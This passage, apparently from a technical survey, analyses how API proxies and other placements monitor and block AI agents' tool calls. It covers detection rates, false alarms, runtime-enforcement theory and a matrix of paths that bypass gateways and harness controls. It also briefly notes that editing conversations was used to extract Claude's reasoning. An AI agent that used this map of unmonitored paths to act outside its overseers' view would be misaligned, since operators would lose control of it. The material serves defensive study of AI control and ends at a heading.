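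Editing is also risky because some providers now check whether a conversation has changed. Claude's encrypted reasoning passes through the harness and back to Anthropic. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that people had made Claude reveal this reasoning by editing the preceding conversation, and were using the results to train other models. The API therefore now ties each block of reasoning to the standing instructions, the tool list and all the earlier messages. If any of these change, the API returns an error or, if the developer has chosen this option, drops the affected reasoning and continues. This check applies to every account that uses Claude Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2. For several other recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5, it applies to accounts created since 31 August 2026.

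When Claude Code receives this error, it removes the earlier reasoning, retries the request and leaves that reasoning out of all later requests. The session continues, but the model has to work without it. Anthropic warns that dropping reasoning can significantly increase the amount of text the model produces, which the operator pays for.

The API can compare only the versions of the conversation that it receives, so a proxy should be able to make the same edit in every request without causing an error. If the proxy removes a tool from every request, the tool list Anthropic receives never changes, but removing the tool partway through, perhaps because the agent has started to behave suspiciously, changes the list and the check fails. Similarly, a proxy that masks personal data can replace a customer's name with the same stand-in in every request, but using a new stand-in each time would change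 the history. Even a routine update to the masking rules could affect every conversation in progress.

A proxy may be able to remove a call from a response without affecting the reasoning that led to it, because the call normally comes after that reasoning. But Anthropic tells developers to return each of the model's turns exactly as the API sent it, so removing the call is still risky. The guidance is stricter for secrets, and a developer who deletes one from the history should also delete all the reasoning that follows its first appearance.

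An edit can also make a whole request fail, because some Claude Code features need both a header and a matching field in the request body, and a proxy may change one without the other. Anthropic advises operators who want to examine requests to "inspect without modifying". Edits can raise costs too, because providers charge less for the opening part of a conversation if they have recently processed the same text. After an incident in 2026, LiteLLM, which makes an API proxy, added tests that fail if a system message in mid-conversation makes a session lose this discount.

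These drawbacks are a reason for a proxy to inspect everything but edit rarely. For instance, it can protect customer data by refusing a request that contains it and letting the user remove the data, which leaves the conversation intact. Blocking a tool call without an edit is harder, because the harness has usually received the first part of the response by the time the proxy can block the call.

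### When the check itself fails

The choice between failing closed (refusing the call) and failing open (letting it through) arises at every step, because each step can fail in its own way. The systems described here make it differently:

| What goes wrong | What happens | System |
|---|---|---|
| The judging model doesn't answer | The call goes to review and does not run | Yang |
| No rule matches the call | The call runs, unless the operator changes the default | Yang |
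| The arguments contain too many levels to read in full | The call counts as suspicious | Yuan and colleagues |
| A search for sensitive data cannot finish | The proxy does not send the request | Sasidharan and colleagues |
| A new policy fails to load | The last working policy stays in force | Sasidharan and colleagues |

The second row probably matters most in practice, because outages are rare and usually noticed, while calls that match no rule arrive all day. A system can fail closed during every outage and still let through any harmful call that its rules don't describe. Yang's system lets an operator send unmatched calls to review instead, though this could mean a great many reviews.

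However, if the proxy fails closed, a broken judge can stop every agent in the company. An operator can limit the damage by failing closed only for actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting files or sending data out, and failing open for the rest. The proxy also needs a time limit for the judge, because an overloaded judge that takes a minute to answer is almost as bad as a broken one.

### What the tests show

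The published evaluations are small, and in most of them the people who built the system also wrote the test cases.

| System | Test | Harmful cases stopped | False alarms | Median or typical delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentWarden (Sidik and Rokach) | 500 tasks, 447 calls | 38 of 100 hostile tasks (the agent's model refused another 54) | About 22 calls | 0.1 ms for rules, about 800 ms for the judge |
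| Aegis (Yuan and colleagues) | 48 attacks, 500 harmless calls | 48 | 6 calls (1.2%) | 8.3 ms |
| Governed MCP proxy (Uppala) | 200 hostile tasks | All, by design | No permitted call refused in a separate test | 1.5 ms |
| PayPal's proxy (Sasidharan and colleagues) | Load test | Does not judge tool calls | Does not judge tool calls | 4 ms |

AgentWarden blocked 117 of the 447 calls it intercepted (26.2 per cent) and let the other 330 through. Of the blocked calls, 78 were to the shell or sub-agent tools, which it always refuses, so they don't show whether it can tell a good command from a bad one. Even if every other block was correct, the 22 false alarms mean it stopped about one harmless call in 16. Sidik and Rokach also report that the judge made no mistakes in a separate test, but it had only 11 cases and they call it a "smoke test".

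AgentWarden did much worse on AgentDojo, a public prompt injection benchmark that other researchers built. Across 949 attacks, it reduced the attackers' success rate only from 90.3 to 88.9 per cent. A likely reason is that the calls looked ordinary, since a message or payment to the wrong person uses the same tool as a legitimate one and contains no dangerous pattern. Sidik and Rokach instead explain the result by saying that these attacks hide in tool results, while AgentWarden checks calls. That seems less likely, because an agent normally has to make a tool call to obey the hidden text.

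Aegis stopped all 48 attacks in its test, but Yuan and colleagues chose them from known techniques and acknowledge that Aegis's patterns may miss new ones. Its six false alarms were all legitimate database queries that used the word OR, which also appears in a common type of attack. Yang's results also need caution, because Yang wrote and labelled the 300 cases alone and added rules after the second, larger set revealed gaps. The scores on that set therefore don't show how well the rules handle unseen cases.

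### How many alarms are real

Even a very accurate check produces mostly false alarms when harmful calls are rare. Suppose a company's agents make a million tool calls a day, ten of which are harmful. The proxy detects 95 per cent of harmful calls and raises a false alarm on 0.1 per cent of harmless ones. On an average day, it would raise about 1,000 false alarms and detect nine or ten harmful calls.

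```
real alarms:   10 × 0.95          = 9.5
false alarms:  999,990 × 0.001    ≈ 1,000
share real:    9.5 / 1,009.5      ≈ 0.9%
```

Fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. If each alarm takes a person two minutes to review, the reviews take about 34 hours a day, and a tired reviewer may start to approve everything. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.001 per cent.

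Some published tests produced no false alarms, but they are weak evidence that false alarms are rare. Yang's list of 50 simple patterns raised none because it flagged so little, and it missed most of the harmful actions. AgentWarden raised none in one test that had only 12 harmless tasks. At the 1.2 per cent that Yuan and colleagues measured, the company would have 12,000 false alarms a day, and at the 9 per cent Yang measured with the judge, 90,000. Real traffic may be easier than these tests, since Yang chose harmless cases that resemble harmful ones. But tests of this size could not establish such a low rate. If a system raised no false alarms on 500 harmless calls, its true rate could still be as high as 0.6 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Supporting a claim of 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000 harmless calls without an alarm. An operator can collect that many by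 running the rules on its own traffic without blocking anything.

If the proxy blocks calls automatically, false alarms interrupt the agents instead of taking up a reviewer's time. An agent that makes 200 calls in a task, each with a 0.1 per cent chance of a false alarm, has about an 18 per cent chance of at least one wrongful block. If the false-alarm rate is 1.2 per cent, that chance rises to about 91 per cent. The agent may find another way to finish, but operators whose agents run long tasks need a much lower false-alarm rate than those whose agents make a few calls per task.

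### How much delay the checks add

Delays also add up over a long task, because an agent usually needs the result of one call before it can choose the next. If each check takes 800 milliseconds, 200 calls in sequence take an extra 160 seconds. Rules that take 0.1 milliseconds per check would add 0.02 seconds to the same task, and Aegis, at 8.3 milliseconds, would add less than two seconds.

The 800 milliseconds is a rough guide. Sidik and Rokach elsewhere give 2,094 milliseconds for the same judge, which would add about seven minutes over 200 calls. In the AgentDojo test, the average over all calls was 340 milliseconds, or 68 seconds for 200 calls. The 4 milliseconds for PayPal's proxy covers only the request's path to the provider, so it doesn't include work on the response, where a tool call would arrive.

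An operator can avoid most of this delay by using rules for the clear cases. If only one call in ten goes to the judge, the delay for a task of 200 calls falls from 160 seconds to 16. The reduction depends on which calls the operator considers clear. In the failing-build example, `python check_build.py` looks like a routine command, so the rules would probably allow it without sending it to the judge.

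## Which rules can be enforced from the API boundary

An API proxy can enforce a rule exactly only if the messages it has received by the time it must decide are enough to separate permitted runs from forbidden ones. This follows from the theory of runtime enforcement, which concerns the rules a monitor can enforce by watching a program run and stepping in. For example, a proxy with sensible rules may let `python check_build.py` through even when the test suite goes on to upload a customer record, because the command looks the same either way. A rule strict enough to stop the upload would also stop ordinary test runs.

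### Monitors that stop a program

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, considered a monitor that checks each step a program is about to take and halts the program if the step would break a rule. Firewalls and most access controls in operating systems work this way. Schneider showed that such a monitor can enforce a rule only if the rule meets three conditions:

1. It judges each run by itself, without comparing it with other possible runs.
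2. Once a run has broken it, nothing that happens later can put things right.
3. Any run that breaks it does so after a finite number of steps.

Rules that meet all three are called safety properties, and informally they require that nothing bad ever happens. If `s` is a run and `s[..i]` is its first `i` steps, the definition is:

```
if s breaks the rule, there is some i such that
every run beginning with s[..i] also breaks it
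```

One of Schneider's examples is a rule against sending messages after reading a file. The monitor only has to track whether the program has read a file. After a read, it halts the program if the program tries to send a message. An API proxy could do much the same with tool calls by recording when the model calls a tool to open a file and blocking any later call to an email tool.

This works only if the monitor recognises every way of reading a file and every way of sending a message. Schneider warns that some of these ways may be "buried deep within the bowels of the target". An agent with a shell can send data using many programs, and in the failing-build example the test suite sends it without the model requesting this.

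The monitor also needs enough control to stop the program. A rule that no user may wait longer than a fixed number of seconds is a safety property, but no monitor can enforce it by halting a program, because time keeps passing after the program stops. Similarly, an API proxy can stop the agent by withholding the model's next response, but a program that the harness has already started will keep running. In *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms*, Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider later refined Schneider's account of what such monitors can enforce.

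### Holding back, inserting and only watching

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, studied monitors that can suppress a program's actions and insert others, as well as halt the program. Such a monitor can hold back a series of actions while making them appear accepted to the program, then release them once the whole series turns out to be acceptable. It can therefore enforce some rules that a halting monitor cannot, such as a rule that is broken midway through a transaction but satisfied again by the end. Ligatti and colleagues require any monitor to be sound, meaning that whatever it lets out obeys the rule, and transparent, meaning that it preserves the behaviour of runs that already obey the rule.

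A proxy can hold several tool calls from one response until it has checked them all. It can't hold them much longer than that, because the model usually needs the result of one call before it can write the next, and the proxy would have to invent that result. Ligatti and colleagues describe the same problem with email, where a monitor can't pretend to send a message and then wait for the reply before deciding whether to send it.

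*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. One of its examples is a rule that forbids logins for three time units after a failure. A monitor can enforce this rule by refusing logins, even though it cannot prevent the failure or the passing of time. Another example is a rule that requires a delivery within three time units of every request. A monitor cannot enforce this rule because it can neither make the delivery happen nor stop time from passing.

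An API proxy can refuse new deployments for half an hour after one fails. But it can't guarantee a health check within ten minutes of every deployment, since the model may never request one. The proxy can prevent tool calls but only observe their results, because the command has already run by the time a result arrives. It can still keep the result from reaching the provider. Basin and colleagues assume that the monitor can at least observe every action, so their scheme doesn't cover the upload by the test suite, which the proxy can't observe.

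*What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) brings this line of theory to agents, using a gate that decides before a tool call runs.

### Rules that no single run can settle

Even a monitor that observed everything could not enforce some rules. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives the example of noninterference, which requires that the commands of users with high clearance have no effect on what users with low clearance observe. To judge one run, a monitor would need to know what the low-clearance users would have observed without those commands, which is a fact about a different run. Clarkson and Schneider call rules about whole sets of runs hyperproperties.

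Suppose an agent reads a confidential salary file, and a contractor then asks it whether the budget allows another hire. The agent answers "no". The answer contains no salaries, but it may still reveal something about them, depending on whether the agent would have answered "yes" had the salaries been lower. Even a perfect recording of the conversation and of everything on the machine would not show what the agent would have answered in that case.

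The operator can instead enforce a stricter rule that depends on a single run, such as forbidding any message to outsiders once the agent has read the salary file. Schneider notes that monitors said to prevent information flow all work this way. Such a monitor also stops harmless messages, perhaps including one about when the office opens.

In the failing-build example, the company's rule is simpler than noninterference, because a copy of a customer record either leaves the network during a run or doesn't. Someone who could observe the whole run could apply the rule, but the proxy observes only part of the run.

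### Two runs with the same record

Let `e` be an execution, meaning everything that happens during a task on every machine involved, and let `o(e)` be the record it leaves at the API boundary. A rule sorts executions into permitted and forbidden. A monitor at the boundary has only the record, so its verdict is a function of that record, `M(o(e))`.

**Claim.** Some monitor decides the rule exactly if and only if the rule gives the same verdict to any two executions with the same record.

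**Proof.** Suppose `M` decides the rule exactly and `o(e) = o(f)`. Then `M(o(e)) = M(o(f))`, so the rule must permit both executions or forbid both. Conversely, suppose the rule always treats executions with the same record alike. For each record, let `M` return the verdict that those executions share. This `M` is well defined, and it decides the rule exactly. ∎

The second half of the proof shows only that a suitable function exists. Someone still has to find it and write it as a program that runs fast enough. The first half is more useful in practice, because two executions are enough to show that no such function exists.

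The failing build gives two such executions. In execution A, the test suite's reporting feature uploads failed tests, including the customer record, to the outside service. In execution B, a developer has switched the uploads off. The agent never opens the reporting configuration, and the developer's request, the build error, the script, the command and the output are identical in both cases, so `o(A) = o(B)`. The company's rule forbids A and permits B, so no proxy at the API boundary can decide the rule exactly.

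The idea is much older than AI agents. In control theory, *Relative Observability of Discrete-Event Systems and its Supremal Sublanguages* (Cai, Zhang and Wonham, 2013) uses the word "lookalike" for two sequences of events that become the same once the unobservable events are removed, so a controller has to treat them alike. More recently, *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) concludes that a monitor of an agent's effects cannot enforce rules about behaviour it does not observe.

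Different histories can also look the same to a monitor because it discards information. *Access Control By Tracking Shallow Execution History* (Fong, 2004) studies monitors that record which events have happened but not their order. Such a monitor can still enforce several well-known rules, including one that stops a consultant from advising two competing companies. It can also enforce some rules about order, because it can refuse one event once another has happened. But it fails when two histories contain the same events in a different order and a rule requires different verdicts for them. For example, a proxy that records only which tools an agent has used could refuse a commit until the agent has run the tests, but it could not determine whether the agent has edited the code since.

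### Permit both or forbid both

When a permitted and a forbidden execution leave the same record, the proxy has to permit both or forbid both, unless it chooses at random. If it permits the record with probability `q`, it misses the forbidden execution with probability `q` and wrongly blocks the permitted one with probability `1 − q`, so the two error probabilities always add up to 1. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) proves that no decision procedure can bring this sum below 1 when the observations are equivalent.

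Real records are rarely quite identical. An upload takes time, for instance, so the test results might arrive slightly later in execution A. Suppose such clues can change the probability of any verdict by at most `δ`. Then:

```
miss rate + false-alarm rate ≥ 1 − δ
```

If `δ` is 0.1, a proxy that catches 95 per cent of the uploads must also block at least 85 per cent of the harmless test runs, so it does at most slightly better than blocking at random.

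If the monitor permits both executions, a customer record leaves the network whenever uploads are on and the test containing it fails. If it forbids both, the agent can't run the project's tests, so it can't check whether its repair worked. Schneider points out that enforcing a stricter rule always enforces the weaker one too, and that in the extreme case a monitor can enforce any safety property by forbidding everything.

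An operator can choose between these mistakes by comparing their costs. Let `p` be the share of executions with this record that leak data, `L` the cost of a leak and `C` the cost of a wrongful block. Blocking is cheaper when:

```
p × L > (1 − p) × C,   or equivalently   p > C / (C + L)
```

If a wrongful block wastes $5 of a developer's time and a leak costs $50,000, the company should block these test runs if more than about one in 10,000 of them leaks data. The company can't estimate that frequency from the proxy's records, which are the same whether or not data leaked, so somebody has to check the projects or the machines.

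A control that only reports can also return "unknown". *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (2026) describes a case in which an operator withdraws an agent's authority to make certain tool calls, but one gateway doesn't receive the withdrawal and lets a call through. The available observations are identical to those of a withdrawal that worked, so the paper's monitor can report that the evidence is indeterminate. That is useful in an audit, but a proxy holding a tool call must eventually forward or refuse it.

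The operator can also change the system so that the difference no longer matters. If the machine that runs the tests cannot reach outside services, A and B are both harmless and the proxy can permit both. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance* makes the general point that a safety argument that does not rely on the observations is not subject to their limits.

### The verdict has to come before the call

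The claim about records assumes that the monitor can read the whole of `o(e)` before deciding. But to prevent an action, the proxy must decide before it forwards the tool call, when it has only the earlier part of the record and the call itself. It can block all the calls that lead to a breach, and no others, only if any two executions that give it the same information at that point have the same outcome: forwarding the call leads to a breach in both or in neither.

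Many more executions match under this stricter test. For example, the test suite might print a line confirming that it had sent the report. The complete records would then reveal the upload, but only after it had happened. The slight delay in execution A might also help an investigator, but it comes too late to block anything.

*The Agent Knew* (2026) proves a version of this result for two simulated worlds that share the same task, tools and random seed but differ in one decisive fact. Until the agent encounters that fact, it receives the same observations in both worlds and so takes the same actions. Any monitor that reads the agent's context is then equally likely to flag either world, and its score for telling them apart is 0.5, the same as guessing.

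The proof also covers monitors that read the model's internal activations, because the activations depend only on the model's weights and the text it has processed. The provider's wider access therefore gives it no advantage here.

### The rules that developers write

How much this matters depends on the rules people want to enforce. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 84 of the instruction files that developers write for coding agents, usually named `CLAUDE.md` or `AGENTS.md`. The files came from 64 popular public software projects and contained 2,116 statements. Of these, 1,361 (64 per cent) were rules that required, forbade or set conditions on something the agent might do. The rest were descriptions, such as a note that the project uses TypeScript.

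Zheng and colleagues sorted the rules by what a control would have to check. They did not test API proxies, so the last column here is inferred from what crosses the API boundary.

| What the rule concerns | Share of rules | Example from the study | What an API proxy could judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, communication or style | 17% | "Always explain your reasoning before changes." | Most visible replies, usually with the help of a judging model |
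| File contents | 38% | "Prefer const over let." | Text the model writes in a tool call, but not files that a program generates |
| One system event | 29% | "Never push to main directly." | Actions the model requests openly, but not those inside a program |
| Several system events | 16% | "Run the full test suite before committing." | The order of tool calls, but not the movement of data inside programs |

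A proxy is well placed to enforce rules on communication and style, which a control in the operating system could not check. It should also enforce rules on file contents reasonably well, because coding agents often write files through tool calls that include the new text. An edit may contain only the changed lines, though, so the proxy might need an earlier copy of the file to apply a rule about the whole file.

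Even rules about single events are often hard to enforce. The command `git push` usually sends whichever branch the developer has checked out, and the proxy can determine which branch that is only if an earlier message revealed it. A script called `release.sh` might push to the main branch without the word "push" crossing the boundary.

The proxy needs to keep a history to enforce rules about several events. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) shows how a monitor can apply such rules to a record of messages, tool calls and results. A rule might depend on where a payee's details came from or how recently an earlier step took place. The paper excludes rules about the meaning of free text from this method, so a proxy would need a judging model for those.

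The choice of tools also affects what the proxy can enforce. *Tether* (2026) includes a rule against uploading any file copied from `data/servers.csv`, unless the copy has since been rewritten. If the agent has separate tools for writing and copying files, a monitor can follow each copy. With a general shell tool, the monitor has only the text of the commands and can enforce the rule only approximately. Replacing the shell with narrow tools therefore makes more rules enforceable at the boundary, but it also limits what agents can do.

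Another way to make a rule enforceable is to write it about requests instead of effects. "Nothing may push to the main branch" depends on what programs do on the machine, whereas "The model may not request `git push`" depends only on messages that pass through the proxy. Under the second rule, two executions with the same record always get the same verdict. Limits on spending and on the choice of model are also rules about requests. A ban on sending customer records to the provider is another, because sending the request is the forbidden act, although the proxy still has to recognise customer records.

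Most of the rules omit information that any control would need to enforce them. Excluding rules on reasoning and style, Zheng and colleagues found that only 26.4 per cent named all the necessary commands, paths and patterns. Another 64.2 per cent depended on facts about the project, such as which command runs the full test suite, and 9.4 per cent on facts about the current task, such as whether the user had approved an update. Of the rules about several events, 95 per cent depended on facts about the project or task. A proxy that receives the full conversation may find many of these facts there, because the conversation includes project files the agent has read and approvals the user has given.

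These shares probably don't carry over to every operator. The sample favoured recent AI-agent projects. Language models did the initial labelling, and people reviewed 100 statements. Instruction files also deal mostly with how to work on a project. A bank's rules for its agents would probably include more limits on where data may go, and those are among the hardest for a proxy to enforce.

### Can a judging model infer what it cannot observe?

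A good judging model might infer things it hasn't observed, as people often do. For example, a model familiar with the test suite might infer from the command alone that the suite may upload reports.

But the judge would rate the command as equally suspicious in execution B, where uploads are off, because it receives the same input. The proof holds for any function `M` of the record, however capable the model. Background knowledge can improve the judge's estimate of how often such a command leaks data, and so help it choose the less harmful mistake, but it can't help the judge tell the two executions apart.

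A judge can help considerably when the records differ in a way that simple rules miss. If `check_build.py` contained the upload code itself, a judge that had read the script could block the command that runs it, even though the command looks harmless.

Zheng and colleagues tested a judge on this kind of problem, using a language model that allowed or blocked each tool call. They created five agent sessions for each of 38 rules, two that complied and three that broke the rule. One violation was a direct tool call, one ran inside a script that the agent had written earlier, and one was hidden in another file behind a harmless-looking command. The judge's success rate fell to almost zero on the hidden violations. Overall, 70 of the 114 violations went uncorrected, and the judge wrongly interfered with 28 of the 76 compliant sessions.

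The judge in the main test was Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small model, so these figures don't show how well the best judges would do. A stronger judge that used the whole conversation would probably catch more of the violations in scripts, because the text of those scripts crossed the boundary when the agent wrote them. A good judge could also find the problem in a hidden file if the model wrote the file through a tool call, but no judge at the boundary could find it if the file was already on the disk and the agent never opened it.

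The judge would be better used to request the missing fact. *The Agent Knew* recommends this approach, in which a gate fetches the decisive information through a second channel before it allows the action. In the failing-build example, the judge could refuse to release `python check_build.py` until the agent had read the reporting configuration. The setting would then appear in the record, so executions A and B would no longer look alike.

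This works only if the judge knows which file matters and the harness reports that file's contents accurately. The check can also leak the data it is meant to protect. If the judge asked the agent to read the test data as well, the harness would include the customer record in its next request to the provider, and the record would leave the network unless the proxy caught it. A program on the company's own machine could instead inspect the test data and return only a yes or no.

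## Actions that do not pass through the proxy

An API proxy checks what the model requests. Many actions on an agent's machine, like the upload in the failing-build example, happen without a separate request, so the proxy cannot refuse them. Computer security has had a standard for this problem since the 1970s, and researchers have recently begun to measure how far agent controls fall short of it.

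### A check on every access

In 1972 a panel of experts advised the US Air Force on computers that people with different security clearances would share. Some users might write hostile programs, so the panel wanted the system to check every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program. The panel's report, Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), calls such a control a reference monitor and sets three requirements for the mechanism that implements it:

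1. Nobody can tamper with it.
2. The system always consults it.
3. It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), call the second requirement complete mediation. They add that the system needs a foolproof way to identify the source of every request, and that designers should be wary of reusing the result of an earlier check. An agent often runs under a developer's own account, so the operating system may be unable to tell the agent's actions from the developer's. And if a proxy saves its approval of `python check_build.py`, it may approve the same command again after someone has changed the script.

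An operating system can get close to complete mediation because programs have only one legal way to reach its core, the kernel. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) explains that they must use system calls, for example to open a file. Agents have no equivalent, because the model's tool calls cross the API boundary but the harness and every program it starts use the machine directly. *Stop Means Stop* (2026), a study of controls in agent frameworks, notes that if developers wrap each tool in a check, any tool they forget to wrap bypasses it. The study considers this limit intrinsic to any control that depends on where it is placed.

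Anderson's report describes a similar gap in a Honeywell computer of the time. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But the program depended on the operating system, GCOS III, for input and output, and the hardware suspended its check while most of GCOS III ran. Under Anderson's rules, any program exempt from the check becomes part of the security apparatus, so it too must be tamper-proof and small enough to analyse. GCOS III had at least 200,000 instructions, and testers had broken into it repeatedly.

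By the same reasoning, once an API proxy approves `python check_build.py`, the company depends on Python, the test suite and the suite's reporting feature to protect its customer data. Nobody chose those programs for that purpose, and one of them uploads the record.

The report also describes a case where an ordinary machine is adequate. If users can submit database queries but cannot write programs, checking every query is enough, provided that the people who built the system are trustworthy. An agent with a few narrow tools and no shell is similar to these users, while a coding agent is much closer to a user who can write programs.

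### Fifteen paths from a decision to its effect

Saltzer and Schroeder warn that normal use does not reveal unwanted access paths, because normal users don't try them. Somebody has to look for them. Toyoda and colleagues did this for agents. They listed 15 paths by which a model's decision can take effect and grouped them into nine families. The path names here are simplified.

| Family | Path | What happens |
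|---|---|---|
| In-process | In-memory tool | The harness runs a function that affects only its own memory |
| | Direct operation | A tool inside the harness uses a file or network connection itself |
| Spawned processes | Subprocess | The harness starts a program and waits for it to finish |
| | Background process | A program keeps running after the tool call returns |
| Network egress | Direct connection | The harness or a subprocess connects to something other than a tool server |
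| | Local intermediary | Code contacts a program on the same machine, which acts for it or relays its request |
| Remote tool server | HTTP tool call | The harness calls a tool server over HTTP, through a gateway |
| Local tool server | Tool call over pipes | The harness calls a tool server that it started itself |
| | Tool call over a local socket | The same, over another local channel |
| Nested call | Tool within a tool | A tool inside the harness calls a tool server |
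| Delegation | Sub-agent | The harness hands work to another agent |
| Deferred execution | Scheduled job | The harness gives a task to a scheduler or another long-running service |
| Non-dispatch channels | Output without a tool call | The harness acts on the model's ordinary text |
| | Other protocol request | The harness asks a tool server for something other than a tool, such as a document |
| | Request from a tool server | The server asks the harness for something |

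Toyoda and colleagues compiled their list by starting from real harnesses, and two AI models proposed and reviewed candidate lists alongside them. This method is reasonable, but it doesn't prove that the list is complete.

One task can use several paths. In the failing-build example, the harness probably saves `check_build.py` with a direct operation and then runs it as a subprocess. The test suite uploads over a direct connection.

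### What each placement covers

guardscope compares eight designs, starting with a harness that has no control. Three designs use a tool gateway: one for HTTP tool servers only, one that adds egress filtering (blocking outgoing connections except those on an approved list), and one that also routes local tool calls through the gateway. Three more put the control inside the harness, as the harness's own permission system, as permissions combined with a gateway, or as a policy engine that inspects arguments. The eighth puts it in the kernel.

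An action is "checked" (✓) if it crosses a point where the control can evaluate it, "bypassed" (✗) if it crosses no such point and nothing else blocks it, and "prevented" (⊘) if something outside the policy blocks it, such as an egress filter. A question mark (?) means the outcome depends on the deployment. This compact version of the matrix groups the three designs inside the harness in one column because their results are identical, and omits the design with no control because every path bypasses it.

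| Path | HTTP tool gateway | With egress filtering | With local tools as well | Inside the harness | Kernel |
|---|:-:|:-:|:-:|:-:|:-:|
| In-memory tool | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ |
| Direct operation | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ |
| Subprocess | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Background process | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ |
| Direct connection | ✗ | ⊘ | ⊘ | ✗ | ✓ |
| Local intermediary | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ |
| HTTP tool call | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
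| Tool call over pipes | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Tool call over a local socket | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Tool within a tool | ? | ? | ? | ✗ | ✓ |
| Sub-agent | ? | ? | ? | ? | ✓ |
| Scheduled job | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ? |
| Output without a tool call | ✗ | ? | ? | ✗ | ✓ |
| Other protocol request | ? | ? | ? | ✗ | ✓ |
| Request from a tool server | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ |
| **Checked in every deployment** | **1** | **1** | **3** | **5** | **13** |

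Five paths bypass every design below the kernel: direct operations, background processes, local intermediaries, scheduled jobs and requests from tool servers. Combining those designs does not help with these five, but it can help with others. For example, an operator that used both harness permissions and egress filtering would check five other paths and prevent a sixth, the direct connection.

Kernel controls have the widest coverage but the least informative records. They can record which file a process opened or which address it contacted, but not the contents of a message or the tool call behind it, whereas a tool gateway receives the full arguments of every call it relays. In the failing-build example, a kernel control could record a connection to the reporting service, but not that the upload contained a customer's details. Most of the products that Toyoda and colleagues classified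 use designs with narrower coverage, and gateways are the largest group.

Some of the ticks and crosses need qualification. A subprocess counts as checked inside the harness because the permission system evaluates the command that starts it, but not each file the program then opens.

Direct operations probably have better coverage than the matrix suggests, at least in some harnesses. Toyoda and colleagues mark this path as bypassing controls inside the harness, and give Claude Code's tools for reading and editing files as an example. But according to Anthropic, Claude Code's permission rules apply to those tools. The rules also cover some file commands in the shell, such as `cat`, but not a Python script that opens files itself. The University of Vermont warns its Claude Code users that the file tools and the shell reach the same files, and that a control on one does not automatically cover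 the other.

The matrix also seems to understate what a gateway combined with harness permissions can check. It marks nested calls and other protocol requests as bypassing the combination, but a gateway alone may check some of them, and adding permissions should not remove those checks.

Older versions of MCP let a tool server open a request to the harness, for instance to ask the user for confirmation. In the July 2026 version, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) release notes, the server instead answers a call with a result that asks for more input, and the harness repeats the call with the answers attached. A gateway that relays the call should therefore also relay the server's question, and could check it. Servers and harnesses on older versions will keep the gap until they upgrade.

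### A test with 15 actions

Toyoda and colleagues then tested the designs on real software, using 15 actions. Seven were tool calls over HTTP or pipes, and the other eight wrote files, started processes, opened network connections or accessed credentials. A program fed the same actions to the harness in every run, with no model involved. The main harness was Pi, and a second one, OpenClaw, gave the same counts with the HTTP gateway. In most gateway runs, the gateway was part of Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit. The kernel control was ActPlane, built by Zheng and colleagues.

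An independent sensor in the host's kernel recorded what happened during the test, and a program checked each control's log against that record. If a control reported that it had refused an action, the sensor's record had to show no sign of that action. Each run began with an action the control was supposed to deny, and continued only if the control denied it. Without this step, a control that had not finished starting up would have appeared to miss everything.

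| Placement | Seven tool calls | Eight other actions |
|---|---|---|
| HTTP tool gateway | Checked those over HTTP | All bypassed |
| With egress filtering | Checked those over HTTP | 2 prevented, 6 bypassed |
| With local tools as well | Checked all 7 | 2 prevented, 6 bypassed |
| Inside the harness (three designs) | Checked all 7 | All bypassed |
| Kernel (ActPlane) | All bypassed | Checked 7, 1 bypassed |

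ActPlane checked seven of the 15 actions. It allowed six and killed the other, a process that the policy forbade. The eight it missed were all seven tool calls and one network message sent over UDP, a protocol that needs no connection. A kernel control can check an action only if its developers have installed a hook, a point where their code runs, for that kind of event. ActPlane's documentation already listed the UDP gap. ActPlane also failed to load on two other Linux kernel versions that Toyoda and colleagues tried.

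They conclude that the runs confirmed the matrix for the kinds of action they tested. That is fair for the gateways and the controls inside the harness, but it overstates the result for the kernel, where the matrix has ticks for tool calls and ActPlane checked none of them. They explain that the matrix shows the most a control in that position could check, while what a real product checks depends on its hooks. The 13 paths are therefore only an upper limit, and an operator choosing a kernel control needs the measured figure for that product.

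ActPlane missed the tool calls but checked almost every other action, so it complements controls inside the harness, which checked little besides tool calls. Together they would have checked 14 of the 15 actions, all except the UDP message. Egress filtering prevented both direct network actions in its own runs, so adding it would probably have prevented that message too.

One result seems to contradict the matrix. Controls inside the harness are supposed to check subprocesses, but the processes started in the test bypassed them. This is probably because the test started the processes directly rather than through a tool call. Toyoda and colleagues do not list subprocesses among the paths they tested.

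The study's tests covered only four of the 15 paths: direct operations, direct connections, tool calls over HTTP, and tool calls over pipes. The results for the other 11, including every entry that depends on the deployment, come from analysing the designs. The study did not measure whether the controls made good decisions. "Checked" means only that the control had a chance to evaluate the action. AgentWarden, for example, had a chance to evaluate the tool calls in the AgentDojo attacks but stopped very few of them.

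Developers can easily overestimate how much their checks cover. *Governed MCP* (2026) describes the controls in Anima OS, an operating system for agents that is unrelated to Uppala's gateway. The paper's first version stated that Anima OS checked all 123 paths between agents and the system. The author later built a test that listed every path it could reach. Of the 59 it found, 43 (73 per cent) went through a check, and the author withdrew the claim.

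### The request and the execution

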